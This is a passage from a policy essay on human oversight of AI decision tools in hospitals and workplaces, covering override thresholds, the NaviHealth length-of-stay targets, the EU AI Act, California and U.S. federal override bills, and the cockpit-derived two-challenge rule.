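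The harms are reversed when overriding means dismissing a warning. If a nurse wrongly dismisses the software's high-risk flag, the harm is 10, whereas accepting a false alarm leads to an hour of unnecessary observation, a harm of 1. The threshold is now 10/11, so she should be about 91% sure the flag is wrong before dismissing it. The same nurse needs only modest doubt about the software to add care but near certainty to remove it, a difference that a general permission to "use your judgement" leaves out.

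The cautious choice isn't always obvious. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm, and nearly all of these recommendations were for detention. Needless detention is harder to notice than a crime committed after release, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But people can lose a job or a home because of it. An organisation that sets *c* and *m* has to count the harm to people outside it, including harm it will never hear about.

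A nurse also can't calculate *p* during a night shift. Her hospital can help by telling staff how often the system is wrong and which observations should make them doubt it. Suppose that 5% of low scores are wrong, and that sudden confusion is ten times as common among patients with wrong low scores as among those with correct ones. The odds that a low score is wrong start at 1 to 19. If the nurse sees that the patient has suddenly become confused, the odds rise to 10 to 19, or a 34% chance, which is well above the threshold.

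If a better system gets only 0.5% of low scores wrong, the same confusion raises the chance of an error to just 5%. Under the rule, the nurse would need a further reason to override. Staff who learned when to object to an old system may therefore override its replacement too often, so the hospital should update its guidance whenever the software changes.

The studies of judges and screeners suggest what counts as a good reason to override. Staff may have relevant information that the system lacks, as the better judges seem to have had, or may see that the system has used wrong information, as in Allegheny County. A shocking recent case and a general dislike of the software are poor reasons. An unexplained worry may be enough to add care, where the threshold is low, but it should seldom be enough to dismiss a warning.

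The rule assumes that an override corrects the error. If the nurse's replacement is right only half the time, the threshold for a low score rises to *c*/(*c* + 0.5*m*), or about 17%. This matters for decisions with many possible answers, such as a drug dose, where someone can correctly reject the AI's figure but choose another bad one.

The rule also weighs each error by how bad it is for the organisation, which may differ from how bad it is for the nurse. Suppose she expects a scolding for each needless call, which she rates as 3 for badness, and mild regret if she follows a wrong score, which she rates as 1. She will then call only when she is at least 75% sure the score is wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that a recommendation can itself change how bad an error is for the person deciding. She compared bail cases in which judges received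 a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation expects less blame if the defendant reoffends.

Psychological safety should bring the nurse's private threshold closer to the hospital's by making the scolding less likely, but it would not help her estimate *p*. A nurse who is unafraid but misjudges which patients are in danger will override more often, and the results for bail judges suggest that this can be worse than doing nothing.

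### Who may act alone

A second opinion is most useful when the person is unsure. Suppose that asking a doctor always settles the question and counts as 0.3 on the same scale, mostly for the time it takes. For a low score, asking is better than accepting once the chance of error exceeds 3%, because 3% of 10 is 0.3. Asking is better than overriding alone until that chance reaches 70%, because a 30% risk of a needless override also counts as 0.3. For someone considering whether to dismiss a warning, asking is best when the chance of error is between 30% and 97%.

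On these figures, the nurse should nearly always consult someone before dismissing a warning, and should often do so before adding care. But the calculation assumes that the nurse isn't afraid to ask and that the doctor answers at once. If either is false, having to ask first could stop her from doing anything. It is safer to let her begin the extra observation immediately and consult the doctor afterwards. Where the rules require a second opinion, the software could send the case to the doctor automatically, much as the researchers in London asked every physician whether they wanted senior help.

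Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. They also add a compliance layer for people who enforce laws and contracts. A hospital could divide the authority to override as follows.

| Action | Who may take it | What happens while the matter is in dispute |
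|---|---|---|
| Add care or checks that the output did not call for | Anyone who uses the output, alone | The extra care continues |
| Dismiss a serious warning, or take a step that is hard to undo | Two qualified people who agree | The warning stands, or the step waits |
| Stop using outputs for one kind of patient | The nurse in charge of the shift | Staff assess those patients without the software |
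| Stop the whole system | A few named people, with one always on duty | The system stays off until a safety lead approves its return |

The same threshold calculation applies to stopping a system, but the potential harm is larger. Suppose that switching off a working system for a day would do 20 units of harm, because staff would miss some patients it would have flagged, while leaving a faulty one running would do 80. The person on duty should stop the system once the chance of a serious fault exceeds 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. If staff have forgotten how to work without the software, stopping it does more harm and the threshold rises. Keeping up a manual procedure therefore makes it easier to justify stopping the system when something looks wrong.

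Each rule in the right-hand column needs a deadline, because a temporary arrangement can otherwise last for weeks. It must also specify what happens if nobody answers. For a disputed low score, the natural choice is to continue the extra observation until a doctor has seen the patient. If software recommends dismissing an employee and her manager disagrees, she should stay in her job while someone investigates. In both cases the organisation avoids the mistake that would be harder to reverse.

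Varying authority by type of case is more practical than giving more of it to people who have proved that they override well. The differences between bail judges are a reason to consider individual records, but each judge in that study had an average of about 610 cases and 110 overrides. A nurse who overrides twice a month would need more than four years to reach 110, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software several times. The results on hotel reviews and birds suggest testing staff and the AI separately on a sample of each type of case. Staff could have wide discretion where they do better, and would need a colleague's agreement to dismiss warnings where the AI does better.

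People with authority to override also need to know what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for a clearer account of their responsibilities and for contact with others doing the same work.

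Faas and colleagues also describe a theory by Sterz and colleagues, in which an overseer is effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Feeling safe is not one of these conditions. Fear could weaken an overseer's motivation, but so could boredom, and changing who may override does not reduce either.

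### Asking for reasons

Asking staff to explain overrides but not acceptances gives them a reason to accept the AI's output, and the threshold rule shows how strong that reason can be. If writing an explanation places a burden *r* on the nurse, the threshold for overriding rises to (*c* + *r*)/(*c* + *m*). With *r* = 0.5, it rises from 9% to about 14%, so she will accept some outputs she should override. If accepting requires an equally laborious explanation, the two burdens cancel and the threshold returns to 9%.

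Requiring reasons for accepting the AI's output as well as for overriding it might also make people check more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. But the freelancers in Almog's study relied on the AI too little when an evaluator could see how often they accepted its answers. Staff who must justify every acceptance may likewise conclude that their employer thinks less of people who agree with the AI.

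The larger problem is time. If each explanation takes 30 seconds, explaining 10,000 acceptances takes about 83 hours, and people who have to write that many will probably just type "agree with score" each time. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a few words on every override, and a fuller reason on a random sample of acceptances and on any acceptance that would be hard to undo. None of the studies above compares these arrangements, so an organisation should test its choice with planted errors. If reviewers catch no more of the errors when they explain their acceptances at length, the explanations are a waste of time.

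### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar.

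Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most here, because a company would find it hard to argue that a reviewer had it if she couldn't change an output. But the article doesn't say which overrides she may make alone or how quickly someone must answer her. It also requires deployers to suspend a system's use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, but it doesn't require a second person to reject a match.

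Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency as a high-risk use, so the December 2027 date should apply. A ward's deterioration score is more likely to count as part of a medical device, which would give the hospital until August 2028.

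More recently, on 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1979, on AI in healthcare, and SB 947, on automated decisions about employees. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide to the new rules by the law firm Holland & Knight, AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and SB 947 on 1 July 2027.

The text of AB 1979 reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing them. An earlier draft would have required hospitals to "ensure" that professionals actually exercised independent judgement. The California Hospital Association objected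 that hospitals could not enforce this because the judgement belongs to the clinician.

The final wording protects nurses' ability to override a score, so a hospital could comply even if its nurses never did so. It also does not specify what counts as a reasonable step. A hospital that lets nurses override in principle but gives them ten seconds per score would seem to violate the spirit of the law, though regulators have not yet had a chance to rule on this.

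Another Californian bill, AB 2575, was more explicit. An amended version reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required healthcare employers to tell staff in writing that they were authorised to override an output when, in their judgement, the standard of care or the law required it. The bill also included protection from retaliation, but the governor vetoed it. A hospital can still issue such a notice voluntarily, at very little cost.

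SB 947 concerns outputs about employees, not outputs that employees use in their work. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. Accepting the output is therefore the choice that needs explaining, and the reviewer has something close to a veto.

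However, a weakness of the law is that it also lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output, although Holland & Knight describe her as needing "other evidence". Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slow work because his scanner failed to record half his parcels. A reviewer who consults the scanner's log will find the same low count and confirm it, whereas talking to the packer's supervisor may reveal that the scanner was broken. An employer that wants the review to catch errors should require at least one source that the system did not use.

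### Whether oversight can excuse a bad system

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and his first main objection was that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, as the evidence on bail judges suggests. His second was that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because they promise a safeguard that doesn't work. When something goes wrong, he argued, the agency can blame the employee who failed to override the system.

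Green proposed shifting the burden to the institution rather than letting algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues partly answer Green's first objection. The screeners in Allegheny County did resist faulty scores, and a fully automated system would have acted on all of them. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agrees that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can plan for this, as democracies do when they limit officials' power and make them answer to others. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, also treat oversight as one safeguard within a wider system of risk management. They share some of Green's worry, warning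 that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

These replies show that oversight can help, but they don't answer Green's second objection. An agency can still use competent overseers to excuse a system it should not have bought. Overriding is also a poor remedy for some defects. If a score is slightly too high for everyone from one neighbourhood, no single case may look wrong enough to override, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares many cases.

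An employer can meet the objection by using the override recall that staff actually achieve to decide whether a system is acceptable. Team A in the earlier example left 300 errors uncorrected in 10,000 outputs. Its employer should ask whether it would accept an unchecked system that made that many errors, plus whatever harm the needless overrides do. If not, appointing a reviewer doesn't make the system acceptable, and the employer needs a better system or better oversight before going ahead.

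## Removing the penalties for an override

An organisation can give staff clear authority to override an AI system and still penalise them for doing so. A correct override usually benefits someone else, such as a patient, while the employee bears much of the harm from a mistaken one. Suppose a nurse has a written right to override a low score. If she overrides a correct score, she expects a reprimand, a note in her file and some coldness from colleagues, which she rates 4 for badness. If she follows a wrong score, she expects only private regret, which she rates 1, because everyone else would have followed it too.

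Under the threshold rule, overriding is worthwhile for her only when the chance of an error exceeds 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, but her hospital wants her to override at 9%. Between those two figures, she has good reason not to make an override that the hospital wants.

The hospital could close the gap by cutting the penalty for a needless override from 4 to 0.1, or by raising the penalty for following a wrong score from 1 to 40. Either change would lower her threshold to 9%. But the second means punishing staff severely for the software's mistakes, which would give them a strong reason to hide those mistakes.

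A target for agreeing with the AI does more damage than a penalty for mistaken overrides, because it also penalises correct ones. If the target adds a penalty *k* to every override, the nurse's threshold rises to (*c* + *k*)/(*c* + *m*), just as it does when she has to write an explanation. Once *k* is as large as *m*, the threshold reaches 100%, and she is best off following outputs she knows to be wrong. In this example, that happens when *k* reaches 1, a quarter of what she expects to suffer for a mistaken override.

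### The targets at NaviHealth

NaviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage insurers, reportedly set a target of this kind. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated NaviHealth for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents, court records and interviews with current and former employees.

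NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million earlier patients. Case managers gathered the medical records, ran the software, and either pressed for a longer stay or recommended that payment stop. One of the company's physicians made the final decision, so a case manager who disagreed with a prediction could escalate the matter, but only the physician could override it.

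Court records describe the case of Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the software predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, and she lost her first two appeals. A judge eventually found that she had still been "a safety risk" and ruled that the insurer should pay in full, but by then she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

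According to internal documents, NaviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101.

One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be less than 5 days. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would use more than three times the whole allowance, unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who left early to return to hospital, so a relapse could apparently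 improve a case manager's figures.

Former employees said managers asked why a patient had stayed past the predicted date, and questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining. A training document gave case managers replies to use when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, such as "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is good for that purpose, provided someone who can extend the stay pays attention to the answer.

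In 2021, staff in at least two states objected anyway, because patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics, were losing their payments. One employee had raised the same case twice without success. A supervisor replied that the physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told staff to keep documenting their cases as well as they could.

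These employees spoke up even though it was unsafe, which counts against the idea that psychological safety is strictly necessary. But the messages leave out anyone who disagreed and kept quiet, so they can't show how often the pressure silenced people. Ross and Herman also report that case managers who did ask for extensions were mostly refused. Some may have stopped asking because it was risky, and others because they expected to be refused.

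Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her daily caseload. It is unclear how much her disagreements with the software contributed to her firing, and a law against retaliation has to deal with mixed reasons like these.

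UnitedHealth denies using the software to refuse care or encouraging staff to do so, and says that medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. According to the spokesperson, supervisors would look into why a case manager missed the target but would not judge her on that alone.

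Ross and Herman interviewed only a few former employees for each article, and people who have left a company may be angrier than those who stayed. Some of those interviewed thought the software was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. The written targets are stronger evidence, since they come from the company's own documents. Nobody has published how often the case managers were right. According to federal records, most contested denials of nursing-home care are eventually overturned, but patients contest only a fraction of denials, and probably the most doubtful ones.

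Medicare patients brought class actions against UnitedHealth, NaviHealth and Humana, another insurer that used NaviHealth's services. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims in the UnitedHealth case but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue, without deciding whether they were true.

### Pressure without a written target

Staff can feel pressure to agree with an AI system even when no written rule requires it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues had studied the faulty scores. The county intended the tool's score to inform workers' judgement, not replace it. Workers drew on information about families that the tool lacked, but their decisions also reflected what they thought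 the organisation expected, and some felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often.

Interviews with a small group can't show how many decisions this pressure changed. The pressure can't have stopped all disagreement, since screeners in the same county often went against wrong scores. But a worker who thinks she can disagree only so many times a month will probably save her disagreements for the clearest cases. Her override precision would be high and her override recall low. A manager who looked only at precision would think the arrangement was working well.

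### How jurors see a disagreement

Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage staff from overriding an AI, and an employer has less control over it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if the AI had missed it too. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, compared with about half when both had missed the bleed.

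Real jurors see only the disagreements that ended badly. Suppose radiologists dismiss 1,000 flags, and are right to be 95% certain each time that the flag is false. That is above the 91% threshold for dismissing a warning, so every dismissal is sound. About 50 patients will still turn out to have the condition, and each of them could sue. Juries won't hear about the other 950, who avoided needless tests.

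Some legal pressure is useful because doctors should be cautious about dismissing a warning. But a radiologist who worries about being sued may accept flags that she is 99% sure are false. Bernstein and colleagues also found that jurors tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that keeps good records of false alarms may therefore be better able to defend its staff. However, these jurors read short written accounts, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

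### Dropping agreement targets

An employer that wants wrong outputs corrected should stop rewarding agreement with the AI. It can check its performance measures by asking whether an employee who correctly overrides an output could end up with worse figures than a colleague who wrongly accepts it. According to former employees, this could happen at NaviHealth.

Speed targets can have the same effect. A case manager who seeks an extension has more documents to gather and more calls to make than one who lets the payment stop. One NaviHealth case manager, whose list had recently grown to 40 patients, said that doing everything correctly was impossible. If the company had dropped the 1% target but kept the workload, disagreeing would still have taken time that staff didn't have. An employer can reduce this pressure by counting a disputed case as two or three ordinary ones.

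Staff may also be slow to believe that the pressure has gone. In November 2023, NaviHealth lifted separate restrictions that had stopped frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for certain groups of patients. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee told Ross and Herman, describing staff's surprise at their sudden freedom. People with that experience may reasonably wait to see what happens to the first colleague who uses the new freedom.

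The employer still needs a check on needless overrides. Nursing homes used to keep some patients for as long as they could charge for them, so an insurer has a legitimate reason to question long stays. It could ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of both extensions and refusals. That would reveal wasted days as well as premature discharges, whereas under the reported target, every extra day counted as a fault.

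### Separating honest error from recklessness

Many hospitals and airlines already have "just culture" rules, which separate honest mistakes from conduct that deserves punishment. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped popularise the idea in American healthcare, distinguished human error, at-risk behaviour (a risky habit whose danger the person no longer sees) and recklessness. Managers should console people after human error, coach them about at-risk behaviour and punish only recklessness. The table applies this to AI outputs and adds a row for good decisions that turn out badly.

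| Conduct | When overriding | When accepting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision, bad result | Observes a confused patient closely, though the low score was right | Examines a patient, finds nothing wrong and follows a score that was too low | None |
| Honest error | Misreads a blood result and sets a correct score aside | Misreads a blood result and follows a wrong score | Support, and a fix for whatever made the slip likely |
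| Risky habit | Dismisses alerts without opening the chart | Approves scores in batches | Coaching, and a review of the workload |
| Recklessness | Dismisses a serious warning, knowing that nobody has checked the patient | Ignores obvious signs of danger because the score is low | Discipline |

The top row matters most, because most overrides made right at the 9% threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, even though each was a sound decision. If a manager treats a nurse's overrides as errors, even forgivable ones that call for a supportive chat, the nurse will soon learn to override less often to avoid those chats.

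Just culture also has to apply when staff accept an AI output. If a hospital investigates a nurse whenever she overrides a correct score but takes no action when a colleague follows a wrong one, accepting the score remains the safer choice for both.

Someone still has to decide which row a case belongs in, and that person may be the manager who chose the software. An override also looks more careless once everyone knows the patient was fine. The hospital could have a clinician from another ward judge the case before learning how it ended. But the hospital's rules do not bind a jury or a licensing board, so a radiologist whose employer has forgiven her may still lose a lawsuit.

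### Protection through a union agreement

An employer can withdraw a policy it wrote itself, but it usually has to renegotiate a union agreement. Such an agreement could state that staff may override AI outputs and that appraisals may not count how often staff agree with the AI. It could also entitle an employee to bring a representative to any meeting about an override, and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. The arbitrator could weigh mixed reasons for a dismissal without having to fit them to a statute's exact wording.

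AI is already causing conflict between unions and hospitals. The San Francisco radio station KALW reports in *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals over the use of AI. The union also sponsored AB 1979, the law on clinicians' independent judgement, and co-sponsored a second bill that would have protected staff who override AI outputs.

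Unions have interests besides the accuracy of decisions. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the second bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs" (National Nurses United, 2026). That is a proper concern, but it could lead a union to defend overrides that make decisions worse, as the bail judges' overrides did. In return for job protection, an employer could, for example, ask the union to consent to planted errors and to audits that report only team results. Staff without a union would benefit only if the employer extended the same terms to them.

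### The Right to Override Act

In October 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025), which would give U.S. healthcare staff a legal right to override AI outputs. The bill went to the Senate's health committee. It would cover hospitals, health insurers and companies that administer insurance plans.

The bill would require employers that use AI to support clinical decisions to let a professional override an output promptly whenever she judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to obey the law. Employers would also have to tell staff about this right and train them in when and how to use it. They could not penalise her for using it, and the bill defines a penalty broadly, including dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a bad performance review, a lost promotion and a retaliatory investigation.

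Marking someone down in a performance review for departing from predicted lengths of stay would probably count as a penalty. But the bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an output, and NaviHealth's case managers could only recommend such a decision. A separate provision protects anyone who asks the employer for help with a concern about an AI system, which seems a better fit for the staff who complained in 2021.

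Each employer would also need a committee on clinical AI, with at least as many non-managers as managers and members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on the override policy, meet at least every three months to review how the policy was working, and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review these suggestions but would not have to adopt them, so the committee could bring a bad target to senior managers' attention but could not abolish it.

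The limits on data go further than most employers' policies. The bill would prohibit sharing records that show how often a particular professional followed or departed from AI outputs, including records about a group if readers could reasonably infer who its members are. The drafters seem to have intended to cover records like a case manager's monthly chart of deviations from the software's predictions. Employers could still study how well the AI itself performed.

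The bill does not say who counts as receiving shared data. On a strict reading, a ward's trainer might not be allowed to learn which nurse keeps dismissing correct warnings and needs help. The bill also makes exceptions for informing patients about their care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or breaches of the law. A jury could therefore see a radiologist's record of disagreements in a case against her, even if her manager could not.

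The U.S. Senate bill would not protect professionals from malpractice claims over their overrides either. This is defensible, because a patient harmed by a careless override should be able to sue. But the bill would then remove employers' penalties without changing the legal risk that Bernstein and colleagues studied.

An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 for each violation and ten times as much for repeated ones. She could also sue for compensation of up to three times her losses, and for temporary reinstatement while the case went on. An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute could not prevent her from suing.

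For complaints to the department, the bill uses the rules of proof that protect airline whistleblowers. Under those rules, an employee has to show that her protected act contributed to the penalty. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. In a case like Lynch's, a company that cited late paperwork would have to prove that it would have fired her for the paperwork alone.

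### California's AB 2575

California came closer to enacting a law of this kind. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, after healthcare workers told her their employers expected them to follow AI outputs. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she calls their position a "double bind", because they get the blame for following a wrong output and risk retaliation for overriding it.

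CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) summarises the final version of the bill, which would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who provide patient care and allowed those workers to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The summary does not mention the written notice about overriding that an earlier version required, which suggests that lawmakers had dropped it.

The bill, AB 2575, also addressed the other half of the double bind, which is that nurses can be blamed for not overriding the AI. When AI harms a patient, its developer or the hospital may argue that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between their own conduct and the harm. The bill would have ruled out that argument. Nurses could still have faced some blame, because the version legislators considered in April would have let a developer present evidence that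 someone else was partly at fault.

Nurses supported the bill mainly because of their duty to speak for patients. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that this duty includes alerting doctors and the hospital to anything that might not benefit the patient. She added that nurses often don't know what information an AI tool uses and so can't check its work. A nurse in that position may have sound reasons for doubt but be unable to identify the software's mistake, so she could be penalized if her employer asks her to justify herself.

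David Simon, a spokesman for the California Hospital Association, objected that the bill would shield a clinician from any corrective action after an override that harmed a patient. Ortega replied that staff would still have to meet the ordinary standard of care. *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for an April hearing, includes wording that supports her. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a warning without looking at the patient, because she would have been at fault for skipping the examination.

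Simon's objection is stronger when a careful clinician still overrides badly. Most of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm were probably not negligent in any single case. A hospital might want to stop a careful nurse who overrides badly from dismissing serious warnings alone, and she could call that retaliation. It can mostly avoid the dispute by requiring two people to agree on every serious warning, whoever is on duty.

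Other opponents thought the bill covered too much. The nurses' union had co-sponsored it, but the California Medical Association, the main association of doctors, joined a coalition against it that included hospitals and insurers. According to the committee's analysis, the coalition said the bill would burden long-established tools such as basic medication alerts, create "perverse liability incentives" and damage the oversight of clinical quality.

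Sarah Rahman, a physician who oversees clinical software at an Oakland hospital, agreed with the bill's aim but worried that it treated low-risk and high-risk tools alike. According to Capitol Weekly, the state's health department expected to spend $1.8–3.6 million a year implementing the version before the Senate in August, and the Labor Commissioner's office $3–7 million.

Ortega made several concessions. The bill originally prohibited employers from using technology to "replace or limit" a worker's professional judgement. Companies that develop such tools objected that image-reading software already does some of a radiologist's work, and she agreed to remove the ban. She also accepted an amendment that prohibited retaliation only if it was "based solely on" a worker's decision to override or rely on an output.

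Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Holland & Knight report that he did so because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

The first reason has merit, even though the committee had proposed the word "solely" as part of a package to meet opponents' concerns. Employers rarely have only one reason for dismissing someone, so a nurse who had been late twice that year might have found it nearly impossible to prove that she was dismissed solely for her override. The federal bill would make her case easier because it requires only that the override contributed to the penalty.

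His second reason is harder to answer. Whoever decides whether a hospital punished an override or a breach of the standard of care has to understand the medicine. The federal bill partly avoids this problem because its test is whether the professional judged the override appropriate at the time, which an official can investigate without deciding whether she was right. The official would still need clinical advice to recognise a judgement that no competent nurse could have made. In California, a panel of nurses and doctors could give the commissioner this advice.

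Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the state now preserves professional judgement without the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. Nurses do have some protection, because California already bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. That helps a nurse who reports a bad score, but it is less clear that it helps one who overrides the score without complaining about it.

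### Can legal protection replace psychological safety?

The answer depends on what staff fear. Suppose the nurse's loss of 4 from a needless override consists of 2.9 from formal penalties, 1 from her colleagues' coldness and 0.1 from the extra work. The table is based on the assumption that legal protection removes the whole formal part and a psychologically safe team removes the whole social part.

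| What protects her | Remaining cost | She overrides above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 80% |
| A safe team | 3 | 75% |
| Legal protection | 1.1 | 52% |
| Both | 0.1 | 9% |

Legal protection helps this nurse more than a safe team does, but only the two together bring her to the hospital's threshold. As long as she fears either formal penalties or her colleagues' coldness, that fear is at least as bad as her regret over a missed error, so she waits until she is more than half sure. If the coldness counted for 2.9 and the formal penalties for 1, the results for legal protection and a safe team would be reversed. Those values may describe many workplaces better, because worry about image and relationships was the most common reason for silence in the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues. At NaviHealth, formal penalties probably counted for more.

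Legal protection also works only to the extent that staff believe in it. If the nurse thinks there is a 50% chance it would fail her, the formal penalty still counts as 1.45 and her threshold is about 72%, hardly better than with a safe team. She has reason to doubt it, because a lawsuit can take years and she may need a reference from the hospital before it ends. Eye-rolling at the nurses' station will rarely count as retaliation in law, even under the federal bill's broad definition.

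A law may make teams safer if managers behave better because they know reprisals are expensive. It could also backfire if a manager who fears a complaint avoids telling a nurse that she overrides too often, depriving her of feedback she needs. No study described here measures either effect.

A hospital group could test how far formal protection can replace psychological safety by giving some wards a written guarantee against penalties for overriding the AI and planting the same errors in its outputs on all wards. If the guarantee improved how well staff overrode those errors as much on wards with low psychological safety scores as on the others, it would be achieving much of what psychological safety is supposed to achieve.

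A psychologically safe team is also a poor substitute for legal protection when the penalty comes from above the team's supervisor. A NaviHealth supervisor could have welcomed every objection and still have had to report who missed the 1% target. Neither a supportive supervisor nor a right to sue would have extended a patient's stay in 2021 if the physician reviewer did not read the case managers' notes.

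## Raising a concern and getting it answered

Concerns often went unanswered at NaviHealth. Aviation, medicine and car manufacturing have all built routines to prevent this, some of them half a century old.

### Scripted challenges

One of the best-known routines began as a way to deal with a pilot who has stopped responding. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) describes United Airlines' "two-communication" rule, under which crew members should suspect that a colleague is incapacitated if he doesn't respond properly to two remarks, or ignores one about a serious departure from procedure. He may look normal but think poorly for a few seconds or minutes. Most flight managers added that the other pilot should take command if the flight was about to become unsafe.

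The US Army's version is called the two-challenge rule. In *Crew Coordination Saved the Day* (2012), the helicopter pilot Purtee recalls seeing his colleague descend towards a parked helicopter instead of the open space behind it. Purtee asked twice whether his colleague could see the parked helicopter, got no answer, and took the controls. His colleague's microphone had failed. The near-accident lasted about five seconds. Purtee didn't know why his colleague hadn't answered, but the rule required him to act on the missing answer.

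The rule is harder to apply when the other person is healthy and disagrees. Pope imagines a captain who drifts off course and answers a question about it with a rude gesture. If the other pilot then grabs the controls, the two may fight over them. Flight managers therefore softened the rule for such cases, requiring the second pilot only to "be prepared to assume command".

Guttman says in *Video Transcript* that disagreements of this kind are common in medicine, which took the rule from an army aviation manual. *Tool*, from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, tells staff to voice a concern at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they should go to a supervisor, and higher if necessary, and tell the whole team that they have asked for more input. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. AHRQ advises using the rule only when someone may be at high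 risk of harm.

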